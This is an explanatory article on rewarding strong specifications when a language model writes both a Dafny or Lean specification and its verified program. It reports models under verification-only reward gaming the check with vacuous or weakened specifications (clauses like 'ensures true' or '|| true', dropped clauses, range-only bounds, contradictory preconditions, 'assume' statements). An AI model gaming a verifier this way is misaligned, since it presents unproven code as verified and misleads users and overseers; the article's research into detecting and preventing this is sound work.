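# Rewarding strong specifications when a language model writes both the specification and the verified program

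## What does a passing proof establish, and what does it leave open?

Formal verification means proving, in a way a machine can check, that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. The specification consists of a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs for each of those inputs. A verifier is the tool that checks the proof. Work on language models often uses one of three verifiers: Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and Lean, a proof assistant in which the author writes the proof step by step.

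A test suite runs a program on a handful of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that the precondition allows. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give this as the reason to train language models against a verifier, since a model rewarded for passing tests can write code that passes them all and is still wrong on other inputs. But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. This causes little trouble when a person writes the specification, but a model that writes both the specification and the code can pass by writing a specification that demands almost nothing. Researchers have tried to prevent this with extra reward terms, such as comparison with an existing specification, input–output tests, mutation, and checks that the code and specification are equivalent.

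### A method that returns the largest element

The Dafny method below takes an array of natural numbers and returns the largest element, or -1 if the array is empty. It simplifies a running example from *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

```
method Max(xs: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires xs.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < xs.Length ==> xs[j] <= m
{
  m := -1;
  var i := 0;
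  while i < xs.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= xs.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= m
  {
    if xs[i] > m { m := xs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition (the array has at least one element), and the `ensures` line is the postcondition (the element at every position j is at most m). The two `invariant` lines are auxiliary annotations that help the verifier find the proof and are not part of the specification.

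Loops need this help because the verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run. According to the introductory guide to Dafny, the verifier proves that each invariant holds when the loop starts and that one pass through the body preserves it. After the loop, it can rely only on the invariants and the loop condition being false. In Max, i is at least the length of the array when the loop stops, and the first invariant ensures that i is at most the length. So i equals the length, which turns the second invariant into the postcondition. Dafny also proves that the loop ends, usually by automatically choosing a quantity that shrinks on every pass (in Max, the number of elements still to visit).

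According to *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025), Dafny translates the annotated program into an intermediate language, Boogie, which generates logical formulas. An automatic solver such as Z3 then checks them, and the proof passes if every formula holds. A failure means either that the code and the specification disagree, or that they agree but the solver could not prove it.

### Programs and specifications as sets of pairs

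Huang and colleagues treat both the program and the specification as sets of input–output pairs. The program's set, B(P), contains each input x together with the output y that the program returns for it. The specification's set, B(S), contains every pair (x, y) for which the following implication is true:

Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

An implication with a false left-hand side is true, so B(S) contains every pair whose input violates the precondition. Verification proves that B(P) ⊆ B(S), which means that the specification permits everything the program does. It establishes nothing about the pairs in B(S) that are not in B(P).

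Given suitable invariants, the correct Max method verifies against all four specifications in the table below. The specifications differ only in which wrong pairs they allow.

| Specification of Max | [3,1,4,1,5] → 3 | [3,1,4,1,5] → 100 | [] → 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | admits | admits | admits |
| m is at least every element; non-empty arrays only | rejects | admits | admits |
| m is at least every element and is one of them; non-empty arrays only | rejects | rejects | admits |
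| The same, plus m = -1 for an empty array; all arrays | rejects | rejects | rejects |

With `ensures true`, B(S) contains every pair, so the proof passes but establishes nothing about the output. This specification is vacuous, as is one with `requires false`, which allows no input.

The specification in the code above is better than that, but still weak in two ways. Its postcondition is an upper bound, so for [3,1,4,1,5] it accepts 5, 6, 100 and every larger integer. Its precondition also excludes the empty array, for which the method has a perfectly definite answer. Deleting the precondition would not by itself mend the second fault, because a claim about every element of an empty array is true whatever m is. It takes a separate clause:

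```
  ensures xs.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
  ensures xs.Length > 0 ==> exists j :: 0 <= j < xs.Length && xs[j] == m
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < xs.Length ==> xs[j] <= m
```

For this specification, B(S) equals B(P). Because the specification is stronger, the two original invariants are no longer enough to prove it. The proof also needs invariants stating that m is still -1 before the first pass and that after it m is one of the elements seen so far. Without these invariants, the proof fails even though all three strong clauses are true of the code.

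*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines strength by the number of outputs the postcondition accepts for each allowed input. A specification is strong if it accepts exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it accepts more than one for some allowed input. It is infeasible if it accepts none for some allowed input, in which case no program can verify against it. The paper uses "vacuous" only for a precondition that no input satisfies. Huang and colleagues also apply the word to `ensures true`, which is more useful for training. The *DafnyCert* definition of strength covers only allowed inputs, so the third specification in the table is strong even though it excludes the empty array.

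Silva and colleagues applied their definition to 3,910 Dafny methods that had already passed the verifier, and found that 3,323 of the specifications (85%) were weak. Most of the methods came from *VeriEquivBench*, for which Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) knowingly kept incomplete specifications because the detailed ones did not verify, so the figure does not estimate how often verified programs in general have weak specifications. The result still shows that a passing proof implies little about the strength of a specification.

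Weak specifications also occur in carefully engineered systems. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny. Its implementation executed each client request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that filters out duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

Reading a specification does not reliably expose the problem either. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined a specification for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no repeats. Human annotators had labelled it strong, even though an empty result satisfies it for any two arrays.

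### Why callers depend on the specification

In a program with more than one method, a weak specification can cause problems even when the code beneath it is correct, because Dafny verifies each method separately. When one method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's specification and ignores its body. This keeps verification fast and lets a programmer reason about each method in isolation.

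The Dafny guide illustrates this with a method for absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. When checking code that calls the method on 3, the verifier cannot prove that the result is 3, because it relies only on the method's specification, which a method that always returns 0 would also satisfy.

Max has the same problem because its postcondition is too weak. Suppose another method calls Max and then searches the array for the position of m. The postcondition guarantees only that m is an upper bound, so m might be 100, and the verifier cannot prove that the search will succeed. The precondition is also too narrow. It requires every caller to prove that its array is non-empty, which rules out safe calls because Max would also work on an empty array.

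### Strength is not faithfulness

All of this measures the specification against the code. Suppose Max has a bug that makes its loop stop one element early. A specification that made m the largest of all the elements except the last (and -1 if there are none) would match this code perfectly, with no pairs left over, but it would be wrong because the user asked for the largest element of the whole array. Huang and colleagues state explicitly that their measures concern how tightly a specification describes an implementation, and cannot recover an intention that the code does not contain. Agreement with what the user asked for is a separate property, called faithfulness.

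Faithfulness is hard to check because requests are informal and often ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1,2,3,2,4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1,3,4]. Each reading has a strong specification and a program that satisfies it, and Lahiri argues that only the user can settle which reading is right. In the earlier paper, Lahiri found that GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for the first reading when the task called for the second. The request for Max is also slightly ambiguous, since "return the largest element" does not determine what should happen when there is none.

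Checking one formal text against another cannot rule out this kind of error, because both may contain it. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its programming problems two postconditions, one declarative and one executable, and proves that they agree. An expert compared 300 of these problems with their original descriptions and found the same misunderstanding in both postconditions for 9 of them, or 3%, which is a low error rate for automatically generated specifications. All 9 had passed the equivalence proof, the project's test cases and its language-model judges.

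A specification can also describe the code too tightly. Suppose a user requests *a* position of the largest element, and that element occurs twice. Either position is correct, and a faithful specification accepts both. If the code always returns the first, the specification accepts input-output pairs that the code never produces. It is therefore weak by the counting definition of Silva and colleagues, even though none of the extra outputs is wrong. A reward for describing the code as tightly as possible would push a model to require the first position, though the user would accept either. It seems better to call a specification weak only when it admits wrong outputs or excludes inputs that the program handles. The two definitions mostly agree on tasks with one right answer per input, which make up much of the training data in this field.

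### A clash of terms

Some of the papers swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". In Huang and colleagues' paper and both of Lahiri's, a specification is sound if it permits everything the program does, and complete if it permits nothing else. Wang and colleagues call a postcondition "unsound" if it accepts a wrong output and "incomplete" if it rejects a correct one. The upper bound on Max, which accepts 100, is therefore sound but incomplete in the first usage and unsound in the second. A postcondition requiring m to be the first element, which rejects the correct answer 5 for [3,1,4,1,5], is unsound in the first usage and incomplete in the second.

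The reversed usage makes sense because the two groups view specifications differently. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 Lean problems, treats a specification as a filter on programs. A generated specification is sound if every program that satisfies it also satisfies a correct specification, so a weak specification fails this test. Huang and colleagues treat a specification as a claim about one program, and the claim is sound if it is true. "Weak" and "strong" avoid the clash, and the opposite fault can be described as rejecting correct outputs.

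### Three different tasks

How much the gap matters depends on what the model has to write. Ye and colleagues separate writing code, writing specifications and writing proofs, then recombine them. Three of the resulting tasks concern specifications.

In the first, the model receives a finished program without annotations and writes its specification, consisting of a precondition and a postcondition, along with any auxiliary annotations the proof needs. Huang and colleagues train on this task, as do Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) in *Re:Form*, an earlier project that also used feedback from the Dafny verifier. The verifier catches any specification that contradicts the code, so the main remaining danger is that the specification is too weak. Wang and colleagues point out that this kind of work assumes the code is correct. If the code has a bug, the verifier will reject a faithful specification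 and accept one that describes the bug.

The second task, which Wang and colleagues train on, is to write a specification from a description in ordinary language, without seeing any code. The verifier has no program to check, so there is no passing proof to use as a signal, and the specification may admit wrong outputs or reject correct ones. The goal is a specification that is faithful to the description, and evidence of that has to come from test cases, judges or people.

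The third is the joint task, in which the model writes the specification, the code and the proof. A weak specification does more harm here than in the first task because it can hide an incorrect program. Zeng and colleagues describe a binary search that should return the position of a key in a sorted array, or -1 if the key is absent. If the postcondition requires only that the result lie between -1 and the length of the array, a program that never looks for the key will pass verification. In VERINA's version of the joint task, Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a proof that the generated code meets a specification checked by people, rather than the model's own. This works for a benchmark, but a new user request doesn't come with a human-checked specification.

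Most published training runs cover the first or the second task, and their results do not automatically transfer to the joint task. In related work, including that of Ma and colleagues, the model is given a fixed specification and writes only the code and proof.

### Learning from a verifier's verdict

Reinforcement learning turns such checks into a training signal. The model samples several answers to the same prompt, a reward function assigns each answer a number, and training makes the better answers more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Huang and colleagues use with groups of eight, the reward matters only in comparison with the rest of the group. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage of answer i is

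A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. (Wang and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead.) If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the numerators are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Ma and colleagues identify this as a main difficulty with pass-or-fail rewards, since on hard problems every attempt may fail.

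Suppose a model writes four answers for Max, and each gets a reward of 1 if its proof passes and 0 if it fails. The first has the postcondition `ensures true`, and the second has the upper bound with suitable invariants. Both pass. The third has the full three-clause postcondition but lacks an invariant, so its proof fails, and the fourth does not compile. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the two passing answers get an advantage of +1 and the other two get -1. Training therefore encourages the vacuous specification as much as the upper bound, and discourages the strongest attempt as much as the one that does not compile. The reward does not favour stronger specifications, and a vacuous one is much the easiest to prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) documents that trained models collect reward without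 solving the task when specifications are weak.

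## What do models write when verification is the only reward?

In one set of runs for Re:Form, Yan and colleagues rewarded models only for writing programs that compile and pass the verifier. The models became much better at passing, but mostly by writing specifications that require little of the program.

### The verification-only runs

The task was to add a specification and auxiliary annotations to finished code. Yan and colleagues assembled about 20,000 Dafny programs, most of them translated from Python by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote the specifications. They used these as reference specifications to compare with the ones the trained models wrote for the same programs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, first teaching each one Dafny by supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 of the programs, then training it with GRPO on another 4,500, with four attempts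 per program. The models wrote the annotated program without first reasoning in ordinary language.

Yan and colleagues then tested the models on 512 other programs. They reported the share of answers that verify and the share whose specification is at least as strong as the reference. A specification counts as at least as strong if Dafny proves that it allows every input the reference allows and, for those inputs, accepts no output that the reference rejects. The table shows both shares after fine-tuning and after verification-only training.

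| Parameters | Verified | At least as strong as the reference | Verified, but not shown to be as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6% → 92.8% | 18.0% → 20.7% | 15.6% → 72.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 41.6% → 86.0% | 22.1% → 27.0% | 19.5% → 59.0% |
| 3 billion | 48.0% → 85.2% | 26.6% → 30.7% | 21.4% → 54.5% |
| 7 billion | 53.3% → 89.1% | 27.9% → 30.7% | 25.4% → 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 62.9% → 92.6% | 34.2% → 37.3% | 28.7% → 55.3% |

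The last column is the verified share minus the share at least as strong as the reference. This assumes that every specification at least as strong as the reference also verified, as Yan and colleagues' grouping of the results implies.

In describing the training curves, they write that the share of strong specifications kept decreasing under the verification reward, but their tables show it ending a few points higher than after fine-tuning at every model size. Both can be true if the share rose early in training and then declined. Either way, nearly all the growth in verified programs came from specifications that Dafny could not show to be as strong as the reference. Adding a reward for matching the reference raised the share of strong specifications at every size, so reinforcement learning itself was not the cause of the low share.

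A specification that was not shown to be as strong as another is not necessarily weak. Each can rule out something the other allows, and the solver sometimes fails to prove a true implication. The specifications themselves are therefore better evidence of what went wrong.

### What the weak specifications look like

Some consist of clauses that are true of any program. One program in Re:Form has a constructor that creates a board with nine cells. The model gave it fifteen postconditions, including these:

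```
  ensures 500 <= 5000
  ensures "abc" == "abc"
```

None of the fifteen mentions the board. (One is false as printed, so that exact listing would not verify.) A model would score the same without these clauses, so the reward does not encourage them. Presumably the model had learned in fine-tuning to list several postconditions, kept doing so, and filled the list with ones that never fail. In another program, which rewrites an arithmetic expression in reverse Polish notation, the empty clauses are harder to spot. They range over every element of the output, but the condition on each element ends in `|| true`, so it always holds.

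Other specifications give only the *range* of the answer. One method searches a square grid of size n for the cell that contains a princess, marked "p". The reference requires the returned position to be a cell containing "p". The verification-only model wrote this postcondition:

```
  ensures -1 <= position.0 < n && -1 <= position.1 < n
```

On a 2×2 grid it accepts nine positions, five of which are not even cells.

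Yan and colleagues also observed the model *dropping clauses* that it could not verify. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* gives a simple example of what can remain, which in Dafny would look like this:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures |r| == |s|
```

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) calls such a postcondition partial. The postcondition keeps the easy requirement that the output has the same length as the input. It omits the requirements that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input, which together make the method a sort. A method that returned its input unchanged would satisfy this postcondition.

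*Over-restrictive preconditions* also appear in the output of trained models, although the documented cases do not come from the verification-only runs. Yan and colleagues gave a trained Re:Form model a method that divides 100 by x, and it wrote:

```
  requires x != 0 && 100 % x == 0
  ensures y == 100 / x
```

They present this as a success because the specification states explicitly that x must not be zero. But the specification also requires x to divide 100 exactly, so it excludes inputs such as x = 3, for which the method works and integer division gives 33.

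A *one-way implication* constrains the output in one case and leaves the opposite case open. Huang and colleagues found one in a reference specification, for a method that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. In simplified form:

```
  ensures found ==> exists i :: 0 <= i < |items| && items[i].name == name
```

The specification requires the item to be there if the method returns true but requires nothing if it returns false, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. Since this fault occurs in reference specifications, a model could learn it by imitation before any reward is applied.

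Two further routes are possible, but the published runs do not document trained models taking them. One is a *contradictory precondition*:

```
  requires xs.Length > 5 && xs.Length < 3
  ensures m == 1000
```

Like `requires false`, this allows no input, so the proof passes however strong the postcondition looks. The other is an *`assume` statement*, which tells the verifier to accept a fact without proof:

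```
  assume m in xs[..];
```

Here the specification can stay strong while the proof is fake. Huang and colleagues give no reward to any answer containing `assume`, and Ma and colleagues penalise `assume` more heavily than a changed specification. The prompts in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) forbid both `assume` and `decreases *`, which switches off the check that a loop ends. These are precautions, and none of the three papers reports how often a model tried to use either construct.

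### Why training favours them

Each clause of a postcondition must be proved, and a clause about the result of a loop usually needs its own invariant as well. Deleting the clause removes this work without lowering the verification reward, which is the same for one clause as for ten.

Suppose a full postcondition has three clauses, and the model has an independent 80% chance of supplying a working proof for each. The whole specification then verifies 51% of the time (0.8³). With two clauses the figure is 64%, with one it is 80%, and with none it is 100%. Attempts that happen to leave out a clause therefore pass more often, and GRPO makes them more likely, even if the model has no plan to cheat.

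Adding a precondition can only make the method's own proof easier, because the proof can assume it holds. For instance, if the method requires a non-empty array, the model doesn't have to handle the empty case.

This account implies that the pressure towards weak specifications depends on how hard the proofs are. If a model could prove all three clauses every time, the full specification and the empty one would earn the same reward, and training would favour neither. The Re:Form figures are consistent with this. After fine-tuning, 52% to 55% of the verified specifications were at least as strong as the reference at every model size. After verification-only training, that share was 22% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest. The smallest model also went from the lowest verification rate to the highest, which is hard to explain by skill at writing proofs.

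Programs with several methods offer some protection against weak specifications, because a weak specification for one method can make the proof of a method that calls it fail. But this happens only if the caller's specification is strong enough that proving it requires the missing information. A model that writes every specification can weaken them all together.

Dropping a clause saves even more work in the joint task, because the code no longer has to satisfy it. Re:Form kept the code fixed, so it did not test this.

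### How often deployed models write weak specifications

Models that were not trained against a verifier also write weak specifications, though the measured rates vary widely. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to annotate 303 C functions for VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory. At least two of the researchers compared each precondition and postcondition with the intended behaviour, and they judged 116 of 2,727 (4%) to be weakened.

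That average combines two very different rates. In two thirds of the prompts, the model received a formal precondition and postcondition to start from, and it weakened the specification in only 2 of those 1,818 cases. Where the prompt described the behaviour in ordinary language, it did so in 114 of 909, or about one in eight. The second rate is more relevant to a model that writes its own specification, but less reliable. The raters' agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect), and they disagreed most over the ordinary-language cases.

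The intended behaviour was not always demanding, either. For example, one function appends a value to a linked list, but its specification requires only that the list has no cycles before and after. A function that returned the original list unchanged would satisfy it. Fan and colleagues measured departures from the intended behaviour, so a model that reproduced this weak specification counted as preserving that behaviour.

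Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, set a harder test. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-pro a programming-contest problem together with a wrong solution in C, without mentioning that it was wrong, and asked for a specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail. Across 903 wrong programs and three models, 185 of 2,709 attempts (7%) passed. Of these, 74 had specifications too weak to expose the bug, and 111 had specifications that described the buggy behaviour as if it were correct. (The split comes from running the specifications on test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgement.)

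The models produced a passing proof in 7% of attempts with a wrong program and, given the same kind of prompt, in only 18% (277 of 1,500) with a correct one. If correct and wrong programs were equally common, about 27% of the passing proofs would belong to wrong programs. Most of those would have a specification that matches the buggy behaviour, and measuring the specification's strength against the code would not detect this.

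Faria and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They used 110 mostly short Dafny programs, each with a description in comments, and supplied test cases. The verifier checks these tests using only the method's specification, so a weak postcondition makes a test fail. Working together, with repeated attempts at repair, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote specifications logically equivalent to an expert's for 106 of the 110 programs. None of the other four specifications was weak. Three allowed more inputs than the description did, and one required more of the output.

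However, this setup used tests as well as verification, and the tests had already removed weak answers. Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 and found 7 in which the code had verified against a weak or missing postcondition and only the tests had caught the problem.

Models do worse on longer programs. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on 232 of them, many with several methods that call one another, using inputs paired with wrong outputs that a good specification should reject. On a single attempt, its specifications rejected an average of 19.6% of these pairs. That average appears to include answers that failed verification, so weak specifications are not the only reason it is low.

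### Would a filter for vacuous text be enough?

The easiest remedy is to withhold reward from specifications that are recognisably vacuous. Huang and colleagues do this for `ensures true` and `requires false` because their reward gives partial credit for each stage an answer completes. Without the filter, a vacuous specification that verifies would earn 0.5 out of 1, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails its proof would earn 0.2.

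Matching text is easy to get round, as the clauses ending in `|| true` show. A better filter would put the question to the verifier: does the precondition allow at least one input, and does the postcondition reject at least one output? That would catch the disguised clauses and the contradictory preconditions, provided the solver could settle the question. It would not catch the following specification, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote (in slightly different notation) in one of the attempts that Faria and colleagues describe:

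```
method LinearSearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (index: int)
  ensures index == -1 ==> x !in a[..]
  ensures index >= 0 ==> index < a.Length && a[index] == x
```

The method should return a position where x occurs, or -1 if there is none. Both clauses reject some wrong outputs, but neither applies when the result is below -1. A method that always returns -2 therefore satisfies the specification for every array. The missing clause is `ensures -1 <= index`.

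Faults of this kind seem to outnumber vacuous ones, at least when a model has some incentive to avoid vacuity. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the comparison reward. They classed 60 as weak, 51 as impossible for Dafny to verify, and 4 as trivial, so a perfect filter for vacuity would have caught only those 4. The count of weak specifications is somewhat inflated because it includes cases where the comparison with the reference did not parse. Trivial specifications were probably more common in the verification-only runs, where nothing discouraged them.

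A filter also sets a fixed minimum, and every specification that meets it earns the same reward. Training would still favour whichever passing specification is easiest to prove. For the princess in the grid, the range-only postcondition would pass because it rejects every position outside the range, and it needs almost no proof.

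## How can a reward compare a specification with a reference?

To stop models from dropping clauses, Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications that Dafny can prove to be at least as strong as the reference. They kept the code fixed, as in the verification-only runs.

### Two implications

Dafny has to prove two implications, for every input x and every output y. The precondition check is

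Pre_ref(x) ⇒ Pre_gen(x)

which means that the generated specification allows every input that the reference allows. The postcondition check is

Pre_ref(x) ⇒ (Post_gen(x, y) ⇒ Post_ref(x, y))

which means that, on those inputs, the generated specification accepts no output that the reference rejects.

Suppose the reference for Max covers only non-empty arrays and requires m to be at least as large as every element and to be one of them. Four possible answers compare with this reference as follows.

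| Generated specification | Precondition check | Postcondition check |
|---|---|---|
| m is at least every element; non-empty arrays | passes | fails: accepts 100 for [3,1,4,1,5] |
| m is at least every element and is one of them; two or more elements | fails: excludes [7] | passes |
| Identical to the reference | passes | passes |
| The full three-clause specification; all arrays | passes | passes |

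For the upper bound in the top row, one could pose the postcondition check to Dafny as a lemma:

```
lemma PostconditionCheck(xs: seq<nat>, m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0                                   // reference precondition
  requires forall j :: 0 <= j < |xs| ==> xs[j] <= m   // generated postcondition
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < |xs| && xs[j] == m     // reference postcondition
{ }
```

The reference's other clause is the same as the generated one, so only membership is left to prove. Dafny cannot prove it, because it is false when m is 100.

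The postcondition check covers only inputs that the reference allows, and the bottom row of the table shows why. For an empty array, the three-clause specification requires m to be -1, while the reference postcondition requires m to be an element of the array, which is impossible. Without the restriction, the better specification would fail the check because it covers an input that the reference excludes.

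In the earlier notation, where B(S) is the set of input–output pairs that a specification S permits, passing both checks means that B(S) ⊆ B(R), where R is the reference. Adding a passing proof for the program P gives

B(P) ⊆ B(S) ⊆ B(R)

The generated specification must permit everything the program does, and nothing that the reference forbids.

### Why the comparison needs a passing proof

On its own, the comparison has a loophole. Suppose the model writes no precondition and this postcondition:

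```
  ensures m > 5 && m < 3
```

No output satisfies a contradictory postcondition, so Post_gen is always false and the implication in the postcondition check is always true. The precondition check also passes, because the specification allows every input. B(S) is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every B(R). By this measure, a specification with a contradictory postcondition is the strongest possible.

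When the code is fixed, verification rejects a self-contradictory postcondition. Max returns an output for every array, but no output can satisfy the postcondition, so the proof fails. The proof also fails if the postcondition contradicts itself only on some inputs, such as arrays longer than 1,000 elements.

If the *reference* precondition is contradictory and allows no input, both implications hold for any generated specification, including a vacuous one, so the proof does not catch the fault. Checking the reference with Dafny would not catch it either, since a method with `requires false` always verifies.

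### What the comparison reward did in training

The table compares the verification-only models with models also trained with the comparison reward, on the same 512 test programs. The last column is the share of verified specifications that were at least as strong as the reference. This again assumes that every specification at least as strong as the reference also verified.

| Parameters | Verified | At least as strong as the reference | Share of verified |
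|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 92.8% → 65.8% | 20.7% → 30.1% | 22% → 46% |
| 1.5 billion | 86.0% → 72.4% | 27.0% → 40.4% | 31% → 56% |
| 3 billion | 85.2% → 75.0% | 30.7% → 44.7% | 36% → 60% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% → 78.1% | 30.7% → 49.8% | 34% → 64% |
| 14 billion | 92.6% → 85.9% | 37.3% → 55.3% | 40% → 64% |

Fewer programs verified, but many more had a specification that passed the comparison with the reference. The share in the last column had been 52% to 55% after fine-tuning, so it rose for the four larger models and fell for the smallest. At every size, about 30% of all answers still verified without being shown to match the reference. This is unsurprising because a passing proof still earned its own reward.

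These test programs came from the same pipeline as the training data. For a harder test, Yan and colleagues built DafnyComp, a benchmark in which each program chains several LeetCode functions. A specification for such a program has to respect the constraints of every function in the chain. The researchers kept only functions with one input, one output and fairly complex control flow. Claude assembled these into programs with specifications, and the benchmark includes only the programs that Dafny verified.

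The 14-billion-parameter model had trained only on simpler programs. After reinforcement learning, it verified 14.0% of 300 composed programs, up from 8.3%. It matched or beat the reference on only 7.7%, up from 4.7%. Claude, which had generated the training data, verified 2.7%. The improvement in strength is large in relative terms, but it is a rise from about 14 programs to 23, so its exact size is uncertain.

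Yan and colleagues illustrate the effect on the princess-in-the-grid method, for which the verification-only model had given just the range of the answer. The comparison-trained model wrote, in abbreviated form:

```
  ensures position == (-1, -1) ==> NoPrincess(grid)
  ensures position.0 != -1 && position.1 != -1 ==> IsPrincess(grid, position)
```

This is far more informative, and it covers grids with no princess, which the reference excludes. Yan and colleagues call it strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed it is not. Neither clause applies when exactly one coordinate is -1, so the specification accepts (-1, 0) for a grid that does contain a princess, and the postcondition check should fail. (The printed version also omits the condition that every row has n cells, without which Dafny would object to the cell lookups, so it may not be exactly what the model wrote.)

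### Where the comparison falls short

The comparison reward is all or nothing, so a specification that is missing one clause of the reference earns no more from it than `ensures true`. How much this matters depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose a passing proof earns 1, and a verified specification that also passes the comparison earns 2. Of four attempts at Max, one verifies with `ensures true`, one with only the upper bound, and one with the full specification, while the fourth does not compile. The rewards are 1, 1, 2 and 0, which gives advantages of 0, 0, +1.41 and -1.41, so the one strong answer is enough to remove the encouragement for the two weak ones.

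If the full specification instead lacks an invariant, its proof fails and no attempt earns the extra reward. The advantages are then the same as without the comparison. The reward therefore helps on programs where the model already sometimes reaches the reference, but training still favours weak specifications on harder ones.

Dafny can also fail to prove a true implication. Yan and colleagues accept this because Dafny never confirms a false one. However, the failures may depend on how a specification is phrased. A specification that defines the largest element with a recursive function can be equivalent to one that uses `forall` and `exists`, but the solver may need a proof by induction to establish this, and nobody supplies one for the comparison. Models may therefore learn to phrase specifications the way the reference does.

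Some pairs of specifications are not comparable. In one failure that Yan and colleagues classify as weak, the program processes weather readings. The generated precondition requires humidity and pressure to be non-negative. The reference requires every reading to be at least -273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius and makes sense only as a limit on temperature. The precondition check fails because the reference allows a humidity of -5 and the generated specification does not. The model's humidity condition is arguably more sensible, but the model loses the reward because of it.

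The most serious limit is that a specification stronger than the reference earns no extra reward. In the Max table, the specification that covers the empty array scores the same as the one that does not. The quality of the references therefore matters a great deal. Yan and colleagues chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them because it converted 55 of 100 sample programs into verified Dafny, more than any of the other seven models they tried. When a proof failed, their pipeline sent the errors back to Claude for up to ten rounds of repair and kept any version that verified. Weakening a specification can remove an error, so the references were subject to some of the same pressure as the trained models' specifications. The one-way implication about named items, described earlier, is an example of such a weakness in a reference.

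Yan and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on references but argue that references don't limit how strong a specification can be, because trained models sometimes wrote specifications stronger than Claude's. They add that specifications can be ordered by strength, so in principle a stronger one could replace the original reference as training proceeds. This seems sound for fixed code. Each replacement would have to verify, so it would still be true of the program, and the gap between B(P) and B(R) could only shrink. Repeated replacement would eventually push specifications towards describing the code too tightly, for example by requiring the *first* position of the largest element. In these runs, however, the reward accepted stronger specifications but gave no extra credit for them.

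Zeng and colleagues trained a Re:Form model with the same comparison reward on 1,770 LeetCode problems, using the incomplete specifications from *VeriEquivBench* as references. On 200 validation problems, 54% of the model's specifications passed the comparison, but almost none were strong enough to determine what the code returns. The incomplete references are one possible cause. Zeng and colleagues suggest another, which is that the starting model had trained on problems that were too simple.

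### How often are expert references wrong?

References written by people can also be wrong. Zeng and colleagues re-examined 50 expert-written programs and specifications from DafnySynthesis, a Dafny benchmark. An earlier review had found that 10% of the specifications were not the ground truth they were supposed to be. Zeng and colleagues found nine more cases with an ambiguous specification or faulty code, bringing the total to 14 of 50, or 28%. They managed to repair only eight. Their test flags any specification that does not fully determine the code's output, so a few of the nine may be ambiguities that a user would not mind.

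The largest audit concerns *CLEVER*, a benchmark of 161 problems in Lean. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote each reference by hand, which took 25 minutes on average, plus 15 minutes of review by a colleague. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) still found arguable errors in 80 of the 161. They sent their findings to the benchmark's creators, who accepted all of them.

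In 48 of the 80 cases, the error was in how the specification used Lean. The most common mistake, found in 15 problems, was writing "and" where the specification needed "if … then". For Max, this would mean writing "the array is non-empty *and* m is its largest element" as the whole specification. An empty array makes this false whatever m is, so no program can satisfy it. Another 21 references were based on a misreading of the problem description.

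Proving programs correct did not reliably expose these errors. Each of the three AI systems in the audit proved a program correct against 24 to 34 of the flawed references, more often when the flaw made the reference weaker. Comparing a second specification with the reference exposed most of the errors. Comparison is therefore a good way to clean up references before training, provided that someone investigates the disagreements instead of assuming that the model made the mistake.

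### Two-way equivalence in CLEVER

*CLEVER* tests a different task from Re:Form. The model sees a description in ordinary language, writes a specification, and must prove it equivalent to the hidden reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the *reference*. End-to-end success requires both proofs. In a problem about adding two integers, the reference requires the result minus x minus y to be 0. A model wrote that the result equals x + y, which simple algebra shows is equivalent.

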